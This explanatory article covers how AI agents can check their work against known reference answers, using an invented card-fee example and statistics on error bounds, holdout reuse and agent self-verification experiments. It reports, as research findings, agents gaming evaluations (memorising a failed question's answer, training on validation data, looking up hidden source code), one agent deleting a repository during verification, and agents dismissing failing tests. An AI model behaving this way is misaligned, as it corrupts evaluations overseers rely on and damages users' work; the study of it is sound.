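# Giving AI agents worked answers to check themselves against

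## How an agent can use worked answers

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code interpreter. People often give agents a batch of similar tasks, such as reconciling invoices or answering questions from a database. Sometimes they already have the correct answers to a few of the tasks, perhaps because a colleague did those by hand. If the agent gets these answers, it can try its method on the same tasks, compare its results with the answers, and fix the method before it does the rest.

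In this invented example, a payment company asks an agent to compute last month's card-processing fees for 200 merchants. The agent has a file of payments, a price list, and the correct fees for ten of the merchants. According to the price list, a merchant pays 1.2 per cent of its sales plus €0.10 per payment, and the rate drops to 1.0 per cent for merchants with monthly sales above €100,000. The list leaves unclear whether a refunded sale still counts as a sale, and whether a large merchant gets the lower rate on all its sales or only on the part above €100,000.

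Each correct fee is a reference answer, meaning an output accepted as correct for a task, with or without the steps that led to it. A worked example is a task given to the agent together with its reference answer or a demonstration of how someone did it. The ten merchants' tasks are called shown tasks because the agent may see their reference answers. The other 190 are called withheld tasks because the agent may not see their answers, which are used to score it. A benchmark is a standard collection of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents. The benchmark *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the invented case. It contains over 450 questions from analysts' work at the payment company Adyen, many of them about fees, and includes public answers to only a small sample.

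A language model alone produces only text. The software that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and budget is called the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's functions include deciding what the model sees, when validation runs and when work may stop. These decisions determine whether the model can use worked answers as a test. With a code interpreter and an hour of budget, a model can try its method on ten merchants several times. If the harness allows only one reply, the same model can use the ten fees as examples but can't test its method on them first.

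### The known-answer check, step by step

A self-check is any step when an agent tests its own work before submitting it. In a known-answer check, the agent runs its method on shown tasks and compares its results with the reference answers.

The agent first computes the ten fees without seeing the correct ones. An agent that has already seen €700 for a bakery can usually find some combination of charges that comes to €700, so a match is then weak evidence that its method is correct. A well-designed harness releases the answers only after the agent has committed to its own. In one test in *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience, the agent attempts a practice problem and then receives the correct answer.

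Suppose that six of the ten fees match the reference answers, and the agent has to find out why the other four differ. One of the four is the fee for the bakery, which had sales of €50,000 in 1,000 payments, and refunds of €2,000. The agent subtracted the refunds first and got €676, which is €100 plus 1.2 per cent of €48,000. The reference answer is €700. The €24 gap is exactly 1.2 per cent of the refunds, and the four merchants with wrong fees are the only ones with refunds, so the company evidently charges on sales before refunds.

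Locating a fault is harder when the work is one large piece. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes sixteen agents writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because they all kept hitting the same bug. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it broke, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down the faulty ones.

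After the repair, the agent reruns all ten shown tasks, including the six that already agreed. Nine now match. The tenth is a furniture shop with sales of €150,000 in 2,000 payments. The agent computes €1,900 because it applies the lower rate only to sales above the threshold, but the reference answer is €1,700, which fits a rate of 1.0 per cent on all sales. The agent corrects this, reruns the ten tasks, finds that all agree, and applies the method to the 190 withheld merchants.

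Rerunning all the worked answers after a fix guards against breaking something else. In Carlini's project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke parts of the compiler that had worked. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) describes the same problem on DABstep's fee questions, where a function could get one question right and the next one wrong. The agent kept testing candidate functions against the known answers until one version got the whole batch right.

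Ten matches out of ten can be weaker evidence than they seem. Only the furniture shop crossed the threshold, so only one case tests the agent's reading of the large-merchant rule. Judging how well ten matches predict the results for the other 190 merchants requires statistics. An agent could also match all ten answers by storing the ten fees in a table.

### Convention errors and slips

Both mistakes in the example are convention errors, which recur across tasks because the agent has a rule, unit or definition wrong. The agent's treatment of refunds would have made the fee wrong for every merchant with refunds, among both the ten and the 190. A handful of answers can therefore expose the error, and one fix corrects it in both the shown and the withheld tasks.

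A slip is a mistake confined to one task, such as a misread row. Suppose that for one of the withheld merchants, the agent uses the payments of another merchant with nearly the same name. The known-answer check still passes on every rerun, because the agent's rules are right and none of the ten shown fees depends on that merchant. To notice the slip, the agent would need another self-check, such as adding up all 200 payment totals and comparing the sum with the file's total.

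An agent can also make a slip on a shown task, where it does notice the mistake. Correcting the slip doesn't improve its answers on the withheld tasks, and the agent may mistake it for a convention error and change a rule that was right. The full rerun helps protect against this, because a wrongly changed rule tends to break fees that matched before.

Whether a mistake is a convention error or a one-off slip depends partly on how the agent works. If it writes one script for all 200 merchants, a misread column becomes a convention error, and the check will probably find it. If it reads 200 statements one at a time, it can slip on any of them, including those the check doesn't cover. The check also misses a convention error when none of the worked answers depends on that convention. For example, if none of the ten merchants takes payments in foreign currency, the agent's exchange-rate rule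 goes untested.

Egg and colleagues published a trace of an agent making a convention error. They asked the agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which fee rules applied to a certain merchant on a certain day. The agent loaded the manual early on but overlooked that a merchant's monthly fraud rate and other monthly statistics narrow down the applicable fees. It returned 32 fee numbers, which included the right ones and some that didn't apply. A reference answer to any similar question would have exposed the extra fees. Egg and colleagues also observed that agents followed explicitly stated rules well and failed more often on rules that the documents only implied. Known answers are most useful for implied rules, because the agent has read the documentation and still has the rule wrong.

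### What an agent can learn from an answer

Format is the easiest thing for an agent to learn from a reference answer. "€700.00", for example, shows which currency sign and how many decimals to use. This matters because automatic scoring can reject a correct result in the wrong form. Egg and colleagues found a fair number of failures in which agents rounded wrongly, used the wrong separator in a list or replied in conversational text where the question called for a number.

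Conventions, such as how to treat refunds, take more work to learn because the answer itself does not include them. The agent has to infer them from the difference between its result and the correct one.

It is even harder for an agent to work out a method from the answer alone. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 50 computational problems in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. After attempting a practice problem, the agent received either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and then faced a new input requiring the same computation. The model Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of the new inputs after the full explanation and 6 per cent after the answer alone. The answer alone did help some models. On the problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it solved 56.5 per cent with no practice problem, 73.9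 per cent with the answer and 95.7 per cent with explanation and code. An agent with the code only has to adapt a working program, so the highest figures partly measure reuse, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the code. The fee example is a favourable case for giving only the answer, because the method is simple arithmetic and only the conventions are in doubt.

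Finally, a worked answer can show how complete a result must be and when to stop. This matters little for merchant fees, which are either right or wrong, but it matters more for a written report or a screen design. In another part of *AhaBench*, agents question a partner to uncover the hidden explanation behind a strange story. One explanation has to connect a failed rescue, a misidentified object and a remark about a river, and an agent that names the object without the chain of events loses points. The official solution to one such mystery shows how much a full explanation of the next has to cover.

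### The forms such help takes

The shortest form gives only the final answers, in this case the ten fee totals. A full solution adds the working, such as €600 on sales plus €100 on payments for the bakery, or the code that computed the fees. The agent can then compare line by line and see where its own calculation differs. A recorded demonstration is a log of someone doing the task, with the files they opened and the queries they ran. It preserves the order of the work and the failed attempts, which a tidy solution leaves out, but it makes a poor test because two competent people may take different routes to the same fee.

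An agent can be given a test suite, a program that runs its work and reports which tests pass, sometimes without revealing the expected values. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming agent Claude Code, recommends giving the agent this kind of check, or a script that compares its output with a stored correct output, because otherwise the agent stops when the work looks done. A test or answer is a visible check if the agent can consult it while working, and a hidden check if it is used only for scoring.

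The most informative kind of worked answer is a reference program that the agent can query. If the payment company still had its old billing software, the agent could invent a merchant with refunds, foreign currency and sales of exactly €100,000, and read off the fee. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks of this kind. The agent receives a finished program and its user documentation, without the source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. Hidden tests then compare the two. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, includes an instruction to keep the original program and compare outputs against it during the work.

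An agent that can query a working program can get as many examples as it needs, but it has to choose its queries well. If it never tries an input with foreign currency, it won't learn how the program handles one. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) applies the idea to electronic circuits in 18 reconstruction tasks. The agent probes a circuit whose internals it can't see and submits a replacement, which hidden tests compare with the original at each clock cycle. The paper's case studies describe agents that revised their designs after probing but still submitted errors that their own tests had missed.

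### Imitation and private answer keys

People put worked examples in prompts long before agents could run anything. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples before a new question and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, without changing the model's weights. The model imitates the examples without attempting them itself, so it has no answers of its own to compare with the worked ones.

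Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones, and the performance of twelve models on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples had helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Random answers would ruin a known-answer check, because an agent given ten random fees would try to fix a method that was already right. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that solved examples served capable models mainly as a guide to output format, but still gave weaker models some help with reasoning. Both papers tested models well behind today's, but the distinction between seeing examples and checking against them still applies to current agents. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts examples in the prompt as one component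 of the harness, but including them there does not require an agent to test itself on them.

Evaluators also keep reference answers for their own use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises anyone who writes a test task to prepare a known working output that passes all the scoring checks, to prove that the task is solvable and the scoring is sound. The agent never sees this output. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) takes a middle approach, in which one model acts as teacher and has the correct written instructions for a task, while a second model drafts its own. After a failed attempt, the teacher may point out what to change but may not share the correct text.

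### Answers to other tasks and to the graded task

In a known-answer check, the agent sees answers only to tasks that aren't graded. If it could see the correct fee for a withheld merchant, it could copy the fee, and its score would no longer measure whether it can compute one. Help with a graded task can also be subtler than a leaked answer. In the story puzzles of *AhaBench*, the agent at first sees part or all of a model dialogue about the story it has to solve. Over seven stories, these hints shrink to nothing while the solutions to earlier stories accumulate. While it had hints, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored an average of 50 points out of 100 higher than it did on the same stories without any help. On the last story, when it had six solved stories and no hint, the gain was 12.6 points. For the other four models tested, the gain on that story was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from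 zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore forbid any learning method from using the solution of the current target.

*ProgramBench* is a borderline case, because the reference program performs the graded task. Yang and colleagues therefore let the agent run the program but not read it, count it as cheating if a submission merely calls the original, and block internet access. When they restored access as an experiment, a panel of AI judges flagged 20 to 36 per cent of tasks for three of the four models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code.

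Uplift measures how much worked examples help an agent. It is the agent's pass rate on withheld tasks when it has the examples (the aided score) minus its pass rate on the same tasks when it has none (the unaided score). If the invented agent gets 171 of the 190 withheld fees right with the ten answers and 114 without them, its aided score is 90 per cent, its unaided score is 60 per cent, and the uplift is 30 percentage points. The ten merchants shown to the agent count towards neither score.

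## What agreement with a few known answers proves

The agent in the fee example ended up matching all ten known answers, with 190 fees still to compute. How much the ten matches prove about the other 190 depends on how the company picked the ten merchants and how often the agent changed its method before all ten matched. For a calculation simpler than the example would require, suppose that the company drew the ten merchants at random from the 200, and that the agent settled on a method before seeing any answers and got all ten fees right on its first run.

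### Ten out of ten on the first run

Let p be the method's error rate, meaning the share of merchants for which it gives a wrong fee. A merchant drawn at random comes out right with probability 1 − p, and k such merchants all come out right with probability (1 − p)^k. At an error rate of 50 per cent, ten matches in a row would happen about once in a thousand draws, so ten matches practically rule that rate out. At 10 per cent they would happen in about 35 draws out of 100, so that rate remains quite possible. By convention, statisticians reject an error rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives

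p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 26 per cent for ten matches out of ten, 9.5 per cent for 30 out of 30 and 5 per cent for 59 out of 59. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 299 matches with no mismatches. In the fee example, as many as 50 of the 190 withheld fees could be wrong, because a random sample of ten from the 200 merchants would include none of those 50 about 5 per cent of the time.

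Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons that after n operations without a complication, the maximum risk is about 3/n, for n above 30. For ten operations, the shortcut gives 30 per cent, slightly higher than the correct 26.

The bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong fees, not an estimate of it, so a manager who budgets for 50 wrong fees because the bound allows 50 will probably pay for far too much rechecking. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using upper bounds this way and recommend starting from what people already know about the error rate. A manager who knows nothing about the error rate can express that ignorance in more than one way, and the choice changes the estimate. Treating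 every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely beforehand gives an expected error rate of about 8 per cent after ten matches, or 16 wrong fees. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.5 per cent after the same ten matches, or 9 wrong fees.

The formula assumes a random draw, correct reference answers and a method that the agent fixed without seeing those answers. It also assumes that the agent treats the shown tasks like the withheld ones. If the agent double-checks each of the ten but rushes through the 190, the ten cannot reveal the slips it makes by rushing. The formula does not require mistakes to be independent. Applying the wrong refund convention makes the fee wrong for every merchant with refunds, but a random draw still picks up wrong fees in proportion to their number.

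### What a random draw is likely to catch

If an error affects a share s of the tasks, the probability that it appears at least once among k random tasks is 1 − (1 − s)^k. If 40 per cent of the merchants have refunds, a mistake about refunds has a 99.4 per cent chance of appearing among ten tasks with known answers. If only 5 per cent have monthly sales above €100,000, a mistake about these large merchants has a 40 per cent chance of appearing. The example included one large merchant, the furniture shop, but six draws out of ten would have included none. The agent would then have matched every known answer and still charged all the large merchants the wrong fee. Ten wrong fees out of 200 are well within the 26 per cent bound, but they would affect the company's biggest accounts.

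*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a real case in which the example an agent relied on left a rule untested. The agent revised its own instructions, and one revision made it concentrate on passing the first example supplied with each programming task. One task asked for the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of n days, with seven-day weeks. The first example was a year of 14 days, or exactly two weeks. When computing the maximum, the revised agent's program left out the days after the last full week, but a 14-day year has none. The task's second example, a year of two days, would have exposed the mistake.

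A company that knows which merchants are unusual can do better than a plain random draw by using stratified choice. It sorts the merchants into groups, such as large and ordinary, and draws at random within each group. The ten merchants will then include at least one large one, so the company will find any mistake that affects all large merchants.

Stratified choice changes the error bound unless each group's share of the ten equals its share of the 200, in which case the original formula still holds. With nine ordinary merchants and one large one, the bound on the overall error rate rises only from 26 to 27 per cent, which is worth accepting because the large-merchant rule is then tested every time. With five of each, it rises to 43 per cent, because only five ordinary merchants represent 190. The formula doesn't apply at all if somebody picks the ten by hand, however sensibly, because its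 probabilities come from the random draw.

### Fifty attempts at the same ten answers

A method that is right for 70 per cent of merchants matches all ten random answers with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8 per cent. Its 30 per cent error rate is above the 26 per cent bound, and it would rarely pass the check. But if the agent tries 50 such versions, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one matches all ten is 1 − (1 − 0.028)^50, or 76 per cent. If the agent keeps that version and reports ten out of ten, the report is true, but the version is still right for only 70 per cent of merchants, like the other 49.

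If the agent wrote down all 50 versions before seeing any results, dividing the permitted 5 per cent by 50 makes the bound valid again. The formula becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/k), which is 50 per cent for ten answers. This correction, called a union bound, holds even when the versions resemble each other. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the general form for machine-learning competitions. For m classifiers fixed in advance and n test cases, the probability that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2m·exp(−2ε²n). Because this limit grows in proportion to m but shrinks exponentially with n, a few more answers make up for many more versions. In the fee example, using 23 answers instead of ten would bring the bound for 50 versions back to 26 per cent.

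Real revisions are not independent, because most share nearly all their code with the version before. They pass and fail on the same merchants, so 50 revisions give fewer than 50 separate chances to get lucky. If all 50 were identical, the probability of a lucky pass would again be 2.8 per cent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect with 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been unrelated. When this similarity was taken into account, about four times as many models could share a test set under the same guarantee.

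Dependence can also make a misleading pass much more likely, because the agent revises its method in response to the answers it failed to match. An agent that adds a special case for each wrong fee will match all ten known answers after at most ten repairs, without improving the fees it calculates for anyone else.

You can partly tell from the ten answers whether a repair is of this kind. The agent worked out the refund rule from the bakery's €24 gap, and the new rule also gave the correct fees for two other merchants whose amounts the agent hadn't used in the repair. That is decent evidence for the rule. The large-merchant repair is based only on the furniture shop, so any rule that gave €1,700 for that shop would have passed.

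### When earlier results shape the next version

In adaptive data analysis, the results on a set of data determine which analysis somebody tries next on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can mislead. The researchers generated 10,000 training cases and a holdout, a set kept aside for testing, of another 10,000. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could really predict the labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into one predictor. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout because each attribute matched the labels there slightly by chance, and combining the attributes added up these chance correlations.

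Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout. The analyst submits a predictor, and the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training figure. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout figure with random noise added, and each such reply uses part of a fixed budget. This works with thousands of cases, but with ten fees, a single fee moves the score by ten points, and noise large enough to hide that change would also obscure the overall result.

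Dwork and colleagues also give an argument that carries over to small samples. An agent's later versions can depend on the answers only through the replies it has received. If few series of replies are possible, the agent could have arrived at only a few versions, and the correction for versions fixed in advance covers them all. Suppose the agent learns only that "not all ten match" after each failure. The replies before its first success are then always the same, so for 50 versions the correction has to cover only 50. If the agent learns how many matched, each failure can bring ten different replies, and by the third version the correction has to cover 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 possible versions.

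| What the agent can learn or choose | Versions to allow for | Bound with 10 answers | Bound with 59 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, one run | 1 | 26% | 5% |
| Sees the answers, but can only choose among four fixed methods | 4 | 35% | 7% |
| Learns only "not all match", up to 50 versions | 50 | 50% | 11% |
| Learns the number of matches, up to three versions | 111 with 10 answers, 3,541 with 59 | 54% | 17% |
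| Sees the answers and may write any program | no useful limit | none | none |

The four fixed methods fit the fee example if the agent only had to decide whether to subtract refunds and whether to apply the lower rate to all sales. In that case, its two repairs weakened the bound by nine percentage points. If the agent could write any program, it could have written a table of the ten fees, so ten matches by themselves would prove nothing. The replies that protect the proof also give the agent little help with repairs, since "Not all ten match" would never have led it to the refunds.

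Competitors on the platform Kaggle submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote scores well on the leaderboard's cases but no better than chance on others. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so the attacker learns very little from most submissions.

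Blum and Hardt add that analysts who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. This may help explain why reuse has often done less harm than the theory permits. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of substantial overfitting (fitting the peculiarities of the test cases) across more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found the same with AI agents that developed machine-learning models. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores. Another agent could usually reproduce a successful strategy from a description of 32 tokens (short pieces of text), which can hold little information about the peculiarities of a test set.

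The reassurance applies to agents that see only scores. When Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the result at all costs, the agents did overfit, in some cases by training on those examples. A known-answer check also shows the agent the answers, though normally without such an instruction. Gao and colleagues saw an agent exploit repeated questions without being told to maximise the result at all costs. Their agent revised its own memory and its way of selecting evidence while reusing 20 fixed questions, and one accepted revision stored a question it had failed together with the correct answer. The score rose when that question was repeated. A new question shared the word "album" with the stored entry, so the agent retrieved that entry and left out a source it needed.

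In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the count of possible replies to design a procedure for agents that improve themselves. The part of the system that proposes changes is told only which ones were accepted, and the evidence required to accept a change increases as the search goes on. They tested the procedure on a classification problem with 2,000 evaluation cases. Over 30 runs, a rule that always accepted the best-scoring change accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly a fifth of all the changes it accepted. Their procedure accepted no such changes and ended with almost the same accuracy.

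Ten answers is a small sample even for showing that a repair helped. Sun and colleagues compare two versions only on the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. In the fee example there are four such tasks, and the repaired method succeeds on all of them. If the two versions were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 16, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The evidence is weaker still because the agent designed its repairs around two of the four tasks, the bakery and the furniture shop.

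### One final check

The simplest remedy is to keep some known answers back and use them once, after the agent has finished its repairs. If the company has 20 correct fees from a random draw, it can show the agent ten and withhold the other ten. If the finished method gets all ten withheld fees right, the 26 per cent bound applies, however many versions the agent tried. It doesn't matter if the agent memorised the first ten, because only the withheld fees count. One mismatch among those raises the bound to 39 per cent.

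Holding back ten of the 20 answers for a final check makes the agent less likely to find its mistakes. An error that affects 5 per cent of merchants has a 64 per cent chance of appearing among 20 shown tasks, but only a 40 per cent chance among ten. The final check also works only once. If the agent learns which fee was wrong and corrects its method, it has used those ten answers for practice, and the next check needs new ones.

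Some established evaluations keep test data hidden, and *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes two examples. Kaggle gives feedback during a competition but computes the final ranking on hidden cases. The US standards institute NIST often keeps the data from its face-recognition tests secret even after an evaluation has ended.

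Small projects struggle to set aside enough known answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for self-improving agents that splits its test cases once, hides one part from the agents and takes only the pass rate from that part after each round. Most of the hidden parts had four to eight cases, which by the paper's own account show little beyond gross failure. At 95 per cent confidence, passing eight out of eight is consistent with an error rate of up to 31 per cent, and passing four out of four with up to 53 per cent. The paper draws a stronger conclusion from its largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which is weak evidence that the improvement carries over.

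### Whether the shown tasks resemble the withheld ones

All these calculations assume that the shown and withheld tasks are drawn at random from the same pool. In practice the company may have ten correct fees because a colleague did the easy merchants first, or because ten merchants complained and somebody recalculated their fees. Ten matches then give a bound only for easy merchants, or only for merchants who complain. Keeping some of these answers back for a final check doesn't help, because they come from the same unrepresentative group.

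Carefully imitating how the original examples were selected may not be enough either. Researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections using the original procedures. Bertran and colleagues recount that accuracy was noticeably lower on the new sets, but that models that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. This suggests that the drop likely came from differences between the old and new images, and not mainly from reuse of the old test sets. The payment company can avoid the problem for last month's fees by drawing ten names from the list of 200 before asking a colleague to work out the correct fees. For next month's merchants, it would have to draw again or assume that they resemble this month's.

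## Experiments on self-checking without known answers

An agent without worked answers still checks its work. In the fee example, it can run its script, look for negative fees, and confirm that the 200 payment totals add up to the file's total. The unaided score already includes any gains from these checks, so worked answers produce uplift only if they expose mistakes the agent would otherwise miss.

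### The 2023 result and what has changed

A few years ago, models gained little from reviewing their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without feedback from people, tools or other models. Revising often turned correct answers into wrong ones and lowered the overall score. Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that two of the best-known methods had used the correct answers during revision, so the model could learn which of its answers were wrong and leave the others alone.

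Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them* that models struggled to find logical mistakes but were better at correcting them when told where they were. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when the model has reliable outside feedback or has had large-scale training for it. Both conditions are now common, since agents run their own code and read the error messages, and developers train models to check and revise.

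Even revision without outside feedback now helps on some problems. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B solve competition mathematics problems, write a report on the errors in its own solution, and revise, for up to 30 rounds. On problems from the Putnam competition for university students, this raised correct answers from 265 to 293 out of 340, or from 78 to 86 per cent. Nearly all the gain came within ten rounds. On the easier miniF2F-Hard problems, the model got all 197 answers right without any review. A second model then tried to write formal proofs, and on the easier collection it completed slightly fewer with the review step than without, 201 against 204 out of 244. The difference is small enough to be chance, though Liu and colleagues suspect that too much self-questioning can confuse a model on easy problems.

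### From the first solution to the final one

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents improve after their first complete solution. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which agents carry out by typing terminal commands. Three models, including one of the ten, read the logs and marked the point where the agent first had something it could submit. The researchers then recreated the agent's files as they were at that point and scored them with the benchmark's hidden tests.

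On average, 32 per cent of first solutions and 57 per cent of final solutions were correct. Every model improved, by between 15 and 37 percentage points. The agents tested their work after 99.5 per cent of first solutions, although the harness contained no instruction to do so. The 25-point average gain probably overstates the value of checking, because Luo and colleagues counted the first complete attempt as the first solution even if the agent regarded it as a draft.

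The checks were weak. In the first round, the agents noticed 61 per cent of the wrong solutions and went on to repair 49 per cent of those. Of the solutions that failed a check, 93 per cent were wrong, but passing was much weaker evidence that a solution was correct. Of 100 first solutions, about 32 were correct, and the checks passed about 29 of those along with about 26 of the 68 wrong ones. A solution that passed every check was therefore correct only slightly more than half the time.

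More capable models were better at repairing errors but not at detecting them. GPT-5.5 detected 50 per cent of its wrong first solutions and repaired 75 per cent of those, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 70 per cent and repaired 24 per cent of those. This is probably because a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to detect. Training can improve checking. Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen models on examples in which a stronger model checked and repaired the Qwen models' own attempts, and this raised their pass rates by 10 to 17 points.

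### Reminders, gates and a separate critic

If agents already check nearly everything, changing how they check may improve a harness more than asking them to check more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 designs, using seven models, on 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Some designs told the agent at the start to verify its work, or reminded it along the way. Others used a completion gate, which sends the agent back to check when it tries to finish. The rest gave the work to a critic, a separate, inexpensive model that starts afresh, runs its own tests and reports what it finds.

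| Design | Average gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Average gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost on Terminal-Bench relative to the plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gate | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 times if the gate rejects the work |
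| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 times |

With about 30 tasks and three runs of each, a single run changes a model's score by about one point, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. The result for critics is more convincing because all four critic designs produced an average gain on both benchmarks. Further rounds of review added less than the first. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7 per cent after one round by one critic and 66.1 per cent after four rounds.

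In two cases, a critic found an error that the agent's own tests had missed. In the first, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log lines containing a date and an IP address, tested it, and declared the task complete. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed it. In the second, Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and its own tests passed. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL record had no room for. Both agents fixed the error and passed the hidden tests. Neither critic had a reference answer, so if the benefit of reference answers is measured against an agent without a critic, some of it may come from fixing errors that a critic would have found without them.

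Extra checking can also make an agent fail. One task asked for a code repository that publishes web pages automatically. Qwen3.7-Max, instructed to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. That removed the component that published the pages, so the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Kimi-K2.7-Code, sent back to recheck the same task, left its test content on the published pages and also failed.

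### Self-checks that did not earn their place

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, describe a system that searches for improvements to a harness and keeps those that help on a few practice tasks. They published a record of the self-checks it tried, including those it dropped. One self-check, an auditor for questions about long logs of agents' work, compared every finished answer with the original log. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five and breaking nine. The development record includes the comment "always-verify second-guesses correct answers". On questions about long conversations, a similar auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer could not be confirmed from the material.

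Together, the two auditors improved 7 answers and damaged 15. If improvement and damage were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 per cent of the time. The counts are therefore a good reason not to use the auditors, but only weak evidence that they do harm. Another limitation is that the first auditor ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. A more cautious version of the first auditor, which checked only questions about counts and states and kept each answer unless it conflicted with the log, improved 6 answers and damaged 4.

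Token use was highest on Terminal-Bench. One check had a model write tests meant to break the finished code. It improved results on two practice tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens as the plain agent. Another check, which ran difficult cases through the code, used 3.2 times as many tokens. It helped on one task but made no clear difference across six. A reviewer that had not written the code found real bugs, but the score on the hidden tests did not rise. Critics did help in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which may be because they could run the code and give the agent a failing case, whereas this reviewer could only read the code. The search also used only seven practice tasks, too few to settle whether the two results conflict.

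### Tests that repeat the agent's own mistake

To test its code, an agent has to decide what the correct output would be. If it has misunderstood the task, its expected output will often contain the same mistake as its code. The fee agent that subtracts refunds could write a test for the bakery with an expected fee of €676. Its script would also return €676, so the test would pass. Recalculating the fee from scratch would give the same result, because the agent would still subtract refunds from sales.

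Parashar and colleagues found this pattern in Terminal-Bench checks that agents wrote and graded themselves. Some tests restated the fix, and others computed the expected result with the same formula as the code. When a test failed, an agent sometimes dismissed it as faulty. They concluded that an agent cannot grade the tests meant to challenge its own work.

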